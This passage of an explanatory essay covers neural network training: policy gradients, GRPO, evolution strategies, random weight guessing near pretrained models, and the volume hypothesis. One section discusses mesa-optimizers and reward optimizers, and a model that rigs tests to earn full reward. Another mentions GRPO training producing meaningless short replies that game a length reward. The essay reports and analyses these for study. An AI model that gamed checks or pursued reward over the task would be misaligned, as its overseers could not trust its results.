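Their account covers only training that uses all the examples at every step, though other researchers have seen similar behaviour with random batches. They also assume that the sharpness rises, which nobody has explained. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends the central flow to Adam and connects it to a rival description, rod flow, which treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a moving rod. Rod flow averages over only the fastest back-and-forth movement, while the central flow also averages over the slower growth and shrinking of the swings. In the paper's experiments, both flows stayed close to the actual course of training, including when it reached the edge.

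So gradient descent favours some solutions over equally accurate ones in ways the loss doesn't specify, even when training uses no random batches. The starting weights and learning rate can determine which solution it reaches, although some researchers think it matters more that certain kinds of solution take up more of the space of possible weights.

### Learning from a score

In pretraining, every token comes with a right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the lack of right answers as the main difference between reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples. When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, the tasks are often maths or programming problems, because a computer can check the results. The model writes a whole answer, and a checker gives it a reward of 1 or 0.

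This reward has no useful slope, since the checker's verdict on a given answer doesn't change when the weights do. The probability that the model gives that answer does change, and smoothly. Write p(y) for the probability of output y and R(y) for its reward. The average reward is

E[R] = Σ p(y)·R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Only p(y) depends on the weights, so the gradient is

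∇E[R] = Σ R(y)·∇p(y)

The slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p, which means that ∇p = p·∇log p. Putting this in gives

∇E[R] = Σ p(y)·R(y)·∇log p(y) = E[R·∇log p(y)]

The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so the program can estimate it from a few of them. The program samples an answer from the model, runs a backward pass to find how each weight affects that answer's log-probability, and multiplies the result by the reward. Researchers call this the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing outputs.

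*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) sets the formulas for next-token training and the policy gradient side by side, and they are nearly the same. Both make a sequence of tokens more likely. In next-token training the sequence comes from the data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates it and the reward scales the update.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and makes a single decision. It gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and receives a reward of 1 when it is right. The slope of ln p with respect to w is 1 − p, and the learning rate is 1.

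If p is 0.5, the first success takes two attempts on average. It raises w by 0.5, which raises p to 0.62. If p is 0.001, the first success takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 attempts all fail. Because every failure has a reward of 0, w doesn't change until the first success, which nearly triples p to 0.0027. Eight successes bring p above 0.5 after about 1,600 attempts, most of which come before the first success. A model that was shown the right answer every time would make the same eight updates from eight examples.

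Developers usually subtract the average reward from each reward, so that a failure also changes the weights. This doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 and the average of ∇log p is therefore zero. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward. If every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. With a success probability of 0.001 and groups of eight, this happens in more than 99 groups out of 100.

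*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a real case of this. The developers trained a model with 14 billion weights to repair bugs from real software projects, and only about 5 per cent of its attempts passed any test. In almost every group, every attempt failed. The developers made the training stable, but after 146 steps the model had not learned to fix any new kind of bug.

### How far this is trial and error

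Reinforcement learning fits the phrase "trial and error" better than any other standard way to train a network. The model picks its outputs at random and learns how good they are only from the score. Randomness plays a role here that it doesn't play in pretraining, because a model that always gave its likeliest answer would never come across a better one, and the policy gradient would have no other answers to compare.

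Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how many rewards this can take for a simplified kind of language model. If the model starts with a probability α of answering correctly, the number of rewards it needs grows in proportion to 1/α. If it starts no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, since 20 tokens with ten options each, for example, allow 10²⁰ possible answers. They also prove that no other method could do much better with the same information, so the difficulty comes from the lack of guidance rather than from the policy gradient. The exponential growth disappears if a checker approves or rejects each token as the model writes it.

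Reinforcement learning involves trial and error in the model's behaviour, but not in the changes to its weights. The model tries outputs at random. After a success, the program calculates the slope for every weight, just as in pretraining, to work out how to change it. One can change the weights at random instead, but that is a different method.

### How much one reward can teach

The difference between a score and a right answer can also be put in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. The formulas come from *bits per sample*. When a model sees the right token, it can learn up to −log₂ p bits, which is about 10 bits if it had given that token a probability of 0.001. From a pass-or-fail result it can learn on average at most

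−p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.011 bits when p is 0.001, because one more failure is hardly news.

The Oxford piece uses this to compare how much models can learn from a given amount of computation. During most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning on hard maths problems, the model writes more than 10,000 tokens to get at most one bit. On long software tasks, it may write a million. On this estimate, reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

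As the piece stresses, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post on the debate, collects replies from researchers. One is that the one-bit limit applies only if the reward is a pass or fail given at the end, and that scoring intermediate steps would raise it. Another is that a success that happens once in a million attempts should change the weights more than one that happens once in ten. This is true of single successes (a one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits), but the formula for the average already accounts for it.

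A more serious difficulty for the estimate is that reinforcement learning works so well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that it can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which would be next to impossible in pretraining. The essay speculates that this is because the few bits reinforcement learning provides all concern success at the task. Pretraining provides vastly more bits, but most of them concern incidental features of the text, which are noise for the task. The essay accepts that a few bits are enough only if the model can nearly do the task already, so this method could not teach a model English from scratch.

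Morris and colleagues have the most striking evidence for this view. They froze all of the weights in a language model, about 7 billion, and trained just 13 added numbers, totalling 26 bytes, that adjust the frozen weights in a fixed way. The model's score on a test of school maths problems rose from 76 per cent to 91 per cent with reinforcement learning, but only to 83 per cent with training on worked solutions. With 120 added numbers, the scores were 95 and 84 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on worked solutions has to learn the wording as well as the method, and that 26 bytes can't hold both.

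Some of that gain may have little to do with maths. The paper also cites another group's evaluation, in which the same untrained model scored 88 per cent on the same test. A model can lose many points by giving a right answer in a form that the checker doesn't recognise, and adjusting a handful of numbers could easily fix that. On harder tests the improvement with 13 numbers was still large, from 65 to 75 per cent on one set of competition problems. Morris and colleagues also mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The result fits the idea that reinforcement learning brings out what the model learned in pretraining.

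### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether it ever does more than that. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of a model's attempts was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes good answers more likely without adding any that the original model couldn't produce, and that it even loses some.

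One objection is that, with so many attempts, the original model could reach right answers by wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also right, and finds that the training then helps at any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading the solutions to some of the hardest questions. Of 25 hard school problems that the original model got right, it had solved 24 by valid reasoning at least once. The trained model did so on 23 out of 25. They also found the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests. They read solutions to only a few problems, but lucky guessing seems unlikely to explain the whole effect.

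*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training gives a model new abilities by improving simple steps it can sometimes do already, which it then combines into solutions it had no realistic chance of finding before. Suppose a problem takes two independent steps, and the model gets each right with probability 0.03. It will solve the problem about once in 1,100 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, it will solve the problem about four times out of five.

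This example also shows that the two sides disagree partly about the word "new", since whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts one allows. The solution was always possible, at odds of 1 in 1,100, so a strict critic could call the result sharpening. But any text is possible at some odds, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that an astronomical number of random attempts would eventually produce every solution.

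Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where a small model's trained version departs from the original by running the two side by side on 120 problems from a hard American maths competition. The original model wrote the answer, except that the program used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions. They also tried partial versions of this substitution.

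| How the answer was written | Right on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Original model alone | 10.0% |
| Original model, with "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the original model's own likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model recovered about 90 per cent of the gain, and a single opening word recovered a third of it. The trained model tends to begin with "Alright" and then work through the problem at length, and the word seems to make the original model do the same. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that makes the original model's likely answers even more likely, without any training. It helped on easier problems but not on these, so sharpening in that narrow sense can't explain the gain. Training changed a small number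 of decisions to ones the original model would usually not have made, while the original model could supply nearly everything else.

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most used far fewer, so the results may not hold for the largest models. They also provide little evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Trial and error can find new things if success is common enough to learn from. *bits per sample* cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which found a strategy that surprised human experts. AlphaGo practised against itself, which kept its chance of winning near one half, where each result carries the most information.

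### Training for a goal and having one

Training changes weights according to their effect on the loss or the reward, but it doesn't follow that the trained network is trying to lower its loss or earn rewards. The two-weight network ends up with almost no error, but neither weight stores the target, and the network cannot compute the error. A separate program computed the error during training and isn't needed afterwards.

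*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimised for something from systems that optimise for it themselves. Training optimises an image classifier for low error, but the classifier turns images into labels without searching for anything. A network could also learn to carry out a search, for example by comparing possible plans and choosing the best. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. The network's standard for "best" only needs to have worked during training. If the exit was green in every training maze, a network might head for green things and get excellent rewards until it meets a maze where the exit is red.

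Alex Turner makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the policy gradient, the reward R is a multiplier that sets how strongly to reinforce the output that came before it. A system rewarded for reaching pizza may learn to seek pizza, or may just learn habits that tend to lead there. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, so in this example it would give up the pizza to get the reward. He thinks the many people who expect advanced systems to become reward optimizers misread what the reward does.

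The main reply is that this holds for only some methods. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A system that predicts the reward for each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction is designed to pursue predicted reward. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay addresses only methods like the policy gradient, which reinforce outputs without modelling their consequences.

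Even for the policy gradient, his argument shows that training need not produce a reward optimizer, but it doesn't rule one out. If a model rigs the tests instead of repairing the program, it gets the full reward, and the update makes rigging more likely. A model that worked out what the checker accepts and aimed for that would do well in training. Rigged tests alone don't prove that a model has this aim, because it could have learned a trick that happened to earn reward.

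*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the measure of success that drives learning from the target states that a system acts to bring about. After a model's training stops, only the target states still operate, whereas in people both operate at once. The post argues that newborns have hardly any target states, apart from a few instincts such as suckling, and acquire them through feedback during their lives.

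## Training by random changes to the weights

Unlike standard reinforcement learning, some methods change the weights themselves at random and use only the resulting scores to decide which changes to keep or follow. These methods are the closest to literal trial and error. Efficiency here means how much computation is needed to learn.

### Keeping the changes that help

In the simplest method, the program adds a small random number to every weight and runs the network again. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the new weights. Otherwise it restores the old ones and tries another change.

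The two-weight network from earlier has weights of 1 and 0.5 and a loss of 2. Adding 0.1 to the first weight and subtracting 0.1 from the second raises the loss to 2.25, so the program rejects those changes. Subtracting 0.1 from the first and adding 0.1 to the second lowers the loss to 1.84, so the program keeps them, even though the first weight has moved the wrong way.

Over many attempts, errors like this cancel out. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that if the changes are small enough, the method amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. In outline, every random change is as likely as its exact opposite. If one lowers the loss, the other raises it, so the program keeps only the helpful one. It keeps sideways movements equally often in either direction, so they average out, leaving a drift straight down the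 slope. If σ is the typical size of the change to each weight, the drift averages σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempt.

Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a more tolerant rule from physics, which sometimes accepts a change that raises the loss. The probability of accepting it is e^(−β·ΔL), where ΔL is the increase and β sets how strict the rule is. The average movement per attempt is then

−(βσ²/2)·∇L

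which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The proof holds for any network design, and in simulations Whitelam and colleagues saw the same correspondence in shallow and deep networks with changes of ordinary size.

So a method can be trial and error at every step and still follow the gradient on average, but it needs far more computation than gradient descent. In many dimensions, nearly all of a random step is perpendicular to the gradient, so σ has to be tiny. If we assume the idealised case where the loss curves upward equally in all directions, each attempt with the best σ lowers the loss on average by only about 0.4/d as much as one well-chosen gradient step, where d is the number of weights. With a million weights, it takes roughly 2.5 million forward passes to match one gradient step, which itself takes as much computation as three forward passes.

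### Evolution strategies

Rejecting a bad change also wastes information. If a change makes the network much worse, the opposite change would probably make it better. Evolution strategies make use of the bad results too. According to Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, the original version from the 1960s compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. The modern version works like this:

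1. Make N copies of the network and add random noise to every weight in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve, so small changes are common and large ones rare. Copy i has weights w + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of d random numbers and σ sets their size.
2. Run every copy on the same tasks and give it a score R_i.
3. Subtract the average score from each R_i and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. The result, Z_i, is positive for copies that did better than average and negative for the others.
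4. Move the original weights along the score-weighted average of the noise:

w ← w + (α/N)·Σ Z_i·ε_i

Here α sets the step size. The program then discards the copies and makes new ones from the updated weights.

The two-weight network shows why this works. Four copies of it, made with σ = 0.1 and the noise in the table, have an average loss of 2.025.

| Noise in the two weights | Loss | Improvement on the average |
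|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.411 | 0.614 |
| +1, −1 | 2.247 | −0.222 |
| −1, +1 | 1.843 | 0.182 |
| −1, −1 | 2.599 | −0.574 |

Multiply each copy's noise by its improvement, average over the four copies and divide by σ. This gives 1.96 for the first weight and 3.98 for the second. The slopes of the loss from backpropagation were −2 and −4, so the random copies have recovered the downhill direction almost exactly. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as in step 3, would change the length of the step but not its direction.)

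The same thing happens with any number of weights. Over a short enough distance, a copy's score differs from the original's by σ(g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_dε_d), where g₁ is the slope of the score for the first weight and so on. If we multiply this difference by ε₁ and average over many copies, the term g₁ε₁² averages to g₁, because ε₁² averages 1. The other terms average to zero, because the noise in one weight is independent of the noise in another. The average is therefore σg₁, and multiplying by the noise in any other weight instead gives σ times that weight's slope.

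The four copies in the example balance each other perfectly. Real noise doesn't, and a limited number of copies leaves an error in every weight. Dailey and colleagues split the update into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. On a straight slope, the part along the gradient has an average length of α. The sideways part has a typical length of α√((d − 1)/N). The square of the overlap between the update and the gradient is therefore roughly

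N/(N + d − 1)

or N/(N + d) for a large network. With a single copy this would be 1/d, in line with the overlap of 1/√d for one random direction. To bring the squared overlap up to one half, the program needs about as many copies as there are weights, which is no better than testing the weights one at a time.

OpenAI revived evolution strategies in 2017 and reported that they could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Evolution strategies did much better on control problems and video games, where they performed comparably to reinforcement learning. Backpropagation has less of an advantage there, since the policy gradient is also a noisy estimate from random samples.

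### Making each trial cheaper

Evolution strategies use less memory than backpropagation because they need no backward pass, and they work even when the score has no useful slope. They are also easy to spread over many machines. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so any machine can recreate a copy's noise from its seed alone. The machines therefore need to exchange only seeds and scores, whereas with backpropagation they must combine billions of slopes.

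AI processors work fastest when many inputs pass through the same weights. If every copy has its own weights, the processor spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around this called EGGROLL. The weights between two layers form a grid. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one random number for each row and one for each column, and multiplies the two to get the noise in a cell. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a separate one for each of its million cells. The processor can run all the copies through the shared weights together and add a small correction for each.

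For models with a billion weights and large numbers of copies, this made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies, but not a hundred times faster than backpropagation. The copies ran at up to 91 per cent of the speed of plain inference. The method makes each trial faster but does not reduce the number of trials.

Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small language model from scratch in this way. It had six layers, each 256 neurons wide, and its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, which are hard to train with backpropagation because rounding destroys the slopes it uses. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 copies and found that pretraining needed large ones. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of the standard language-model design that they trained with backpropagation. Random changes can therefore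 pretrain a language model, if only a tiny one, but the comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies train better, because the two networks had different designs.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Far fewer copies may be enough for fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further for a particular purpose. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to every weight of language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using just 30 copies at each step. By their account, earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with a few million weights at most. (Sarkar and colleagues put OpenAI's largest population at 1,440, which is still far more than 30.)

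The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each copy always chose its most likely token, so any differences in scores came from the weights. The comparison methods were GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. All methods had the same number of training attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of the models solved. Its GRPO results used groups of 30 answers.

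| Model | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Evolution strategies outperformed reinforcement learning with all seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested, and usually needed less than a fifth of the attempts to match its score. The smallest model almost never solved a problem at first, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reinforce. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights directly can create copies of the model that occasionally succeed.

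They also rewarded a model for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to reply with meaningless symbols, which earned a high reward for being short. A stronger penalty for differing from the original model's outputs prevented this. Training with evolution strategies didn't produce such replies, even without a penalty.

A second group, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), got less favourable results in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They used the same evolution strategies program on two small models and four sets of maths and reasoning problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 percentage points. The gap was much larger for a Llama model on Countdown, where GRPO reached 37.6 per cent and evolution strategies 15.2. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the two groups' versions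 of GRPO, settings or evaluation methods may explain the conflicting results.

Their main concern was what a model loses while it learns. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

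The weights had also moved about a thousand times further from their starting values than with GRPO, which left around 95 per cent of them almost unchanged. Random noise changes every weight, and much of it remains after averaging. Dailey and colleagues used a step size of 0.0005 and 30 copies. By their formula for the sideways movement, 500 such steps shift each weight at random by about 0.002, twice the noise they added to make a copy.

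It isn't certain that this drift causes the forgetting. Abdi and colleagues found that drift and forgetting occurred together in one model, with one new task and one old one. In the experiment with short answers, Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies kept the model's outputs closer to the original's than GRPO did, for about the same reward. A model's weights can evidently change a lot while its answers to familiar kinds of question hardly change. But similar answers to those questions don't guarantee that the model keeps unrelated skills, which HellaSwag tests better.

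### Why 30 copies can be enough

With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the overlap between the update and the gradient is only about 0.00007. Dailey and colleagues investigated how training can succeed with such a poor estimate. They trained a Qwen model of that size on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, and at each step they scored the parent (the current model) as well as its 30 noisy copies. At first, a fair number of copies scored higher than the parent. Partway through, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The same thing happened on Countdown, with a different language model, and with a network of 60,000 weights that learned MNIST from a random start.

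Dailey and colleagues attribute this to curvature. Once the parent is near a peak, moving a given distance in almost any direction lowers the score. Noise in billions of weights has nearly the same total length every time, so all the copies lose about the same amount. Suppose the parent solves 60 per cent of the puzzles and the copies solve between 50 and 54 per cent. The program subtracts the copies' average score, 52, which removes the loss they share. The remaining differences still indicate which directions are better.

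The update itself is much shorter than the noise in any copy, because most of the noise cancels in the average. With the settings used in the Sudoku run (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30), the update loses only

α²/(Nσ²) = 1/120

as much to curvature as a typical copy does. That is little enough for the progress along the gradient to outweigh it.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Dailey and colleagues reduced the noise until some copies did beat the parent, and training became slower. The scores also vary irregularly as the weights change, and when the noise is very small, this variation hides the differences due to the slope. In the second, they moved the parent only toward the best copy, with a step of the usual length. The parent improved, but less than with the weighted average, so the worse copies also contribute.

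The analysis also suggests why 30 copies can be enough. The average progress along the gradient doesn't depend on the number of copies. Extra copies only reduce the sideways movement, so they stop helping once that movement does little harm. In the Sudoku run, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies, although by the formula the model was still moving about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient.

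Most of that movement would be harmless if only a few directions mattered for the task. If the score depended on 100 directions, for example, the squared overlap within those directions would be about 30/(30 + 100), or 0.23, instead of four billionths. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite several studies that suggest only a few directions matter. Fine-tuning often works even when it can change the weights only along a small set of random directions, and one group found that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward. Morris and colleagues' training of only 13 added numbers is another example.

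This evidence is indirect, because a skill that a model can gain by moving in a few directions might still be sensitive to random movement in the others. The levelling-off at 30 copies is more direct evidence that the movement does little harm, but it comes from a single fine-tuning task and covers only harm to performance on that task. Directions that make no difference to Sudoku may matter for the model's other abilities, which would fit the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues observed. It is also unclear how much depends on pretraining. EGGROLL needed very large populations to pretrain even a small language model. In contrast, 16 copies were enough for the MNIST network, which had no pretraining, but that network was tiny and MNIST is an easy task.

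### Guessing near a pretrained model

Evolution strategies take hundreds of small steps. Gan and Isola asked whether a program could skip the steps and simply guess. They added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and measured how often the result was better than the original. Their measure, the solution density, is the probability that a random change raises the score by at least a chosen margin m:

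δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m]

Here s is the score on a task and ε is noise with a typical size of 0.005 per weight. The density determines how many guesses one needs. If one change in a hundred is good enough, 5,000 guesses will include about 50 good ones, but if only one in a billion is, they will almost certainly include none.

Gan and Isola made 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and tested the changed models on school maths, olympiad maths and Countdown. The share of changes that improved a model rose steadily with its size. Small models mostly got worse whichever way the weights moved, while large ones had many better versions nearby. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood with many better versions a thicket, and contrast it with a haystack, where a better version is as hard to find as a needle.

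In a sample of 500 random changes to each model, the share that matched or beat the original on school maths was 0 per cent for the smallest model and 64 per cent for the largest. On Countdown, the share rose from 8 to 60 per cent. These shares are less impressive than they sound, because about half of the changed copies would beat the original if the noise only moved the score up or down at random. The stronger evidence is that the share of changes that clearly improve the score, for example by 5 per cent, also rises with model size.

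Gan and Isola ranked 500 changes on each of seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. The changes that helped most with one task often hurt performance on others. To measure how much the best changes varied by task, they subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1, so 0 means the same changes do best on every task. This measure also rose with model size.

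Good changes seem to be common near a pretrained model and to become rare as the model gets better at the task. This would reconcile Gan and Isola's result with Dailey and colleagues' finding that nearly all the copies are worse than the parent. Gan and Isola tested models that had not yet trained on the task, and in the Sudoku and Countdown runs, too, many copies beat the parent at the start.

Gan and Isola's training method, RandOpt, is a simple form of trial and error. In the main experiments, it made 5,000 versions of a pretrained model by randomly changing the weights, tested each version on 200 examples, and kept the best 50. Those 50 each answer a new question, and the most common answer is used. No version builds on an earlier one, so a large enough cluster can test them all at once. On 200 processors, a run with 2,000 versions took 3.2 minutes.

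They compared RandOpt with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, giving each the same amount of training computation. The table shows four of their results, again in per cent, including two where RandOpt did badly. OLMo 3 is a language model with openly available training data.

| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, with voting | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
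| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion weights, Countdown | 64.8 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, school maths | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, Countdown | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 3 base, 7 billion, programming | 29.1 | 39.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 |

RandOpt matched or beat the other methods in most of the comparisons. In the programming example, however, it did barely better than a vote among the untrained model's answers, and far worse than any method that trains step by step.

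### How much the guessing explains

Voting accounts for part of RandOpt's advantage. The table's scores for PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies are for a single answer from a single model. When Gan and Isola let these methods vote too, all three reached about 79 per cent on Countdown with the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 Instruct model, which closes more than half of the gap to RandOpt. With only its best guess, RandOpt still improved on the original model but did much worse than with 50. A test on 200 examples is noisy, so some of the winning guesses are probably lucky, and voting dilutes their influence.

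Voting also makes every answer take 50 times as much computation, so RandOpt can need little computation to train but a lot to run. Gan and Isola avoided this by training a single model on the 50 models' answers, though this extra stage uses gradient descent. It raised the score of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on school maths from 58.8 to 74.9 per cent, close to the full vote's 76.4 per cent, and added about 2 per cent to the training computation.

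Some of the gains have more to do with formatting than with ability. Gan and Isola broke down the result for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,319 school maths questions, using a checker that accepted answers only in a set format. RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points on questions that the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and another 12.3 points on questions that it had got wrong. GRPO's gains also came from both. Better weights don't explain all of the 12.3 points, because RandOpt used a vote among 50 models, while the original model answered alone.

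It is also uncertain how strong the rival methods were. Three of the papers tested GRPO on Countdown with the same Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights. GRPO scored at most 14.8 per cent for Qiu and colleagues, 27.5 for Gan and Isola, and 56.4 for Abdi and colleagues. RandOpt scored 52.7 with its 50 votes. These figures are not strictly comparable, since even the untrained model scored 0.7 per cent in Qiu and colleagues' tests and 6.7 in Gan and Isola's. Still, they suggest that a well-tuned GRPO might have done better than the version that lost to random guessing. The favourable results are not fully independent, because Gan worked on the first two of these papers and Qiu also worked on the Sudoku study.

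Gan and Isola use RandOpt to argue that fine-tuning becomes easy after pretraining, so that gradient descent, evolution strategies and plain guessing can all succeed. They don't present it as a better way to train. Their argument fits the experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly brought out abilities that a model already had. They don't settle how far guessing can go beyond those abilities. The gains from larger models and more guesses appeared to level off, and Gan and Isola think further progress may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could be rare again.

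They don't fully know why thickets form, but a small experiment offers a clue. They trained a simple network to continue curves such as waves, straight lines and sawtooths, then tried 1,000 random changes to its weights to see whether any version would continue a particular straight line well. After pretraining on a mixture of curves, different changes gave different plausible continuations, and some fitted the line. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes couldn't improve it. Without pretraining, small changes had almost no effect, and larger ones didn't produce good continuations.

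Language models gave a similar result. RandOpt didn't help GPT-2, an early model with about 0.1 billion weights, and only slightly helped the Qwen model with half a billion weights. When Gan and Isola applied it to models with no pretraining, the Countdown score stayed near zero at every size.

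## Whether random guessing would find networks that generalise as well

Guessing near pretrained weights can work because gradient descent has already found a good region. Guessing from scratch raises two separate questions. The first is how much computation a method needs to find a network that fits the training data. The second is how well that network generalises, meaning how accurate it is on new data. The second question is about learning from experience, so it compares the accuracy of networks that different methods find using the same examples.

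Gradient descent needs less computation than random guessing. Researchers disagree about whether networks trained by gradient descent also generalise better, and some think guessing would find networks about as good if it could run for long enough.

### Guess and check

Guess and check is the crudest kind of trial and error. The program keeps guessing complete sets of weights from scratch until one gets every training example right.

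Suppose there are two classes, such as pictures of a 0 and pictures of a 7, and each guess labels the examples as if by flipping coins. The chance that it gets n examples right is

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 1/2ⁿ

so the program needs 2ⁿ guesses on average. That is about 65,000 guesses for 16 examples and about a billion for 30. With ten classes the chance is 1/10ⁿ, and nine examples already take a billion guesses.

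Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained small image networks with gradient descent, going through the examples 60 times, two at a time. With 32 examples, that makes 960 updates, and almost every run ended with no training errors. Guess and check would need 4.3 billion guesses, by the coin-flip estimate. Even if the program drops each guess at its first mistake, after testing about two examples on average, it does about one and a half million times as much computation as gradient descent. Each further example doubles the number of guesses, so experiments with guess and check have to use tiny datasets.

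### The volume hypothesis

A large network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, and many sets of weights that fit are useless on anything else. Chiang and colleagues point out in the slides of a talk that LeNet, an early design for recognising images, can get every training example right and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Researchers can produce such networks on purpose, but ordinary training rarely ends with one. The usual explanation is that gradient descent favours good solutions, for instance because of its step size.

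In 2023, Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the volume hypothesis, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It holds that, among the solutions (sets of weights that fit the training data), those that generalise well have much more volume than those that generalise badly. The volume of a group of solutions is the probability that a solution found by guess and check belongs to that group. If the hypothesis is right, almost any method that fits the data would probably generalise well, unless it favoured the bad solutions. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, had reported results consistent with this. It trained one network with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients, and every method generalised far better than a simple linear model.

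Chiang and colleagues tested guess and check on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used between 2 and 32 training examples and a LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The resulting networks were about as accurate on new images as those trained by stochastic gradient descent.

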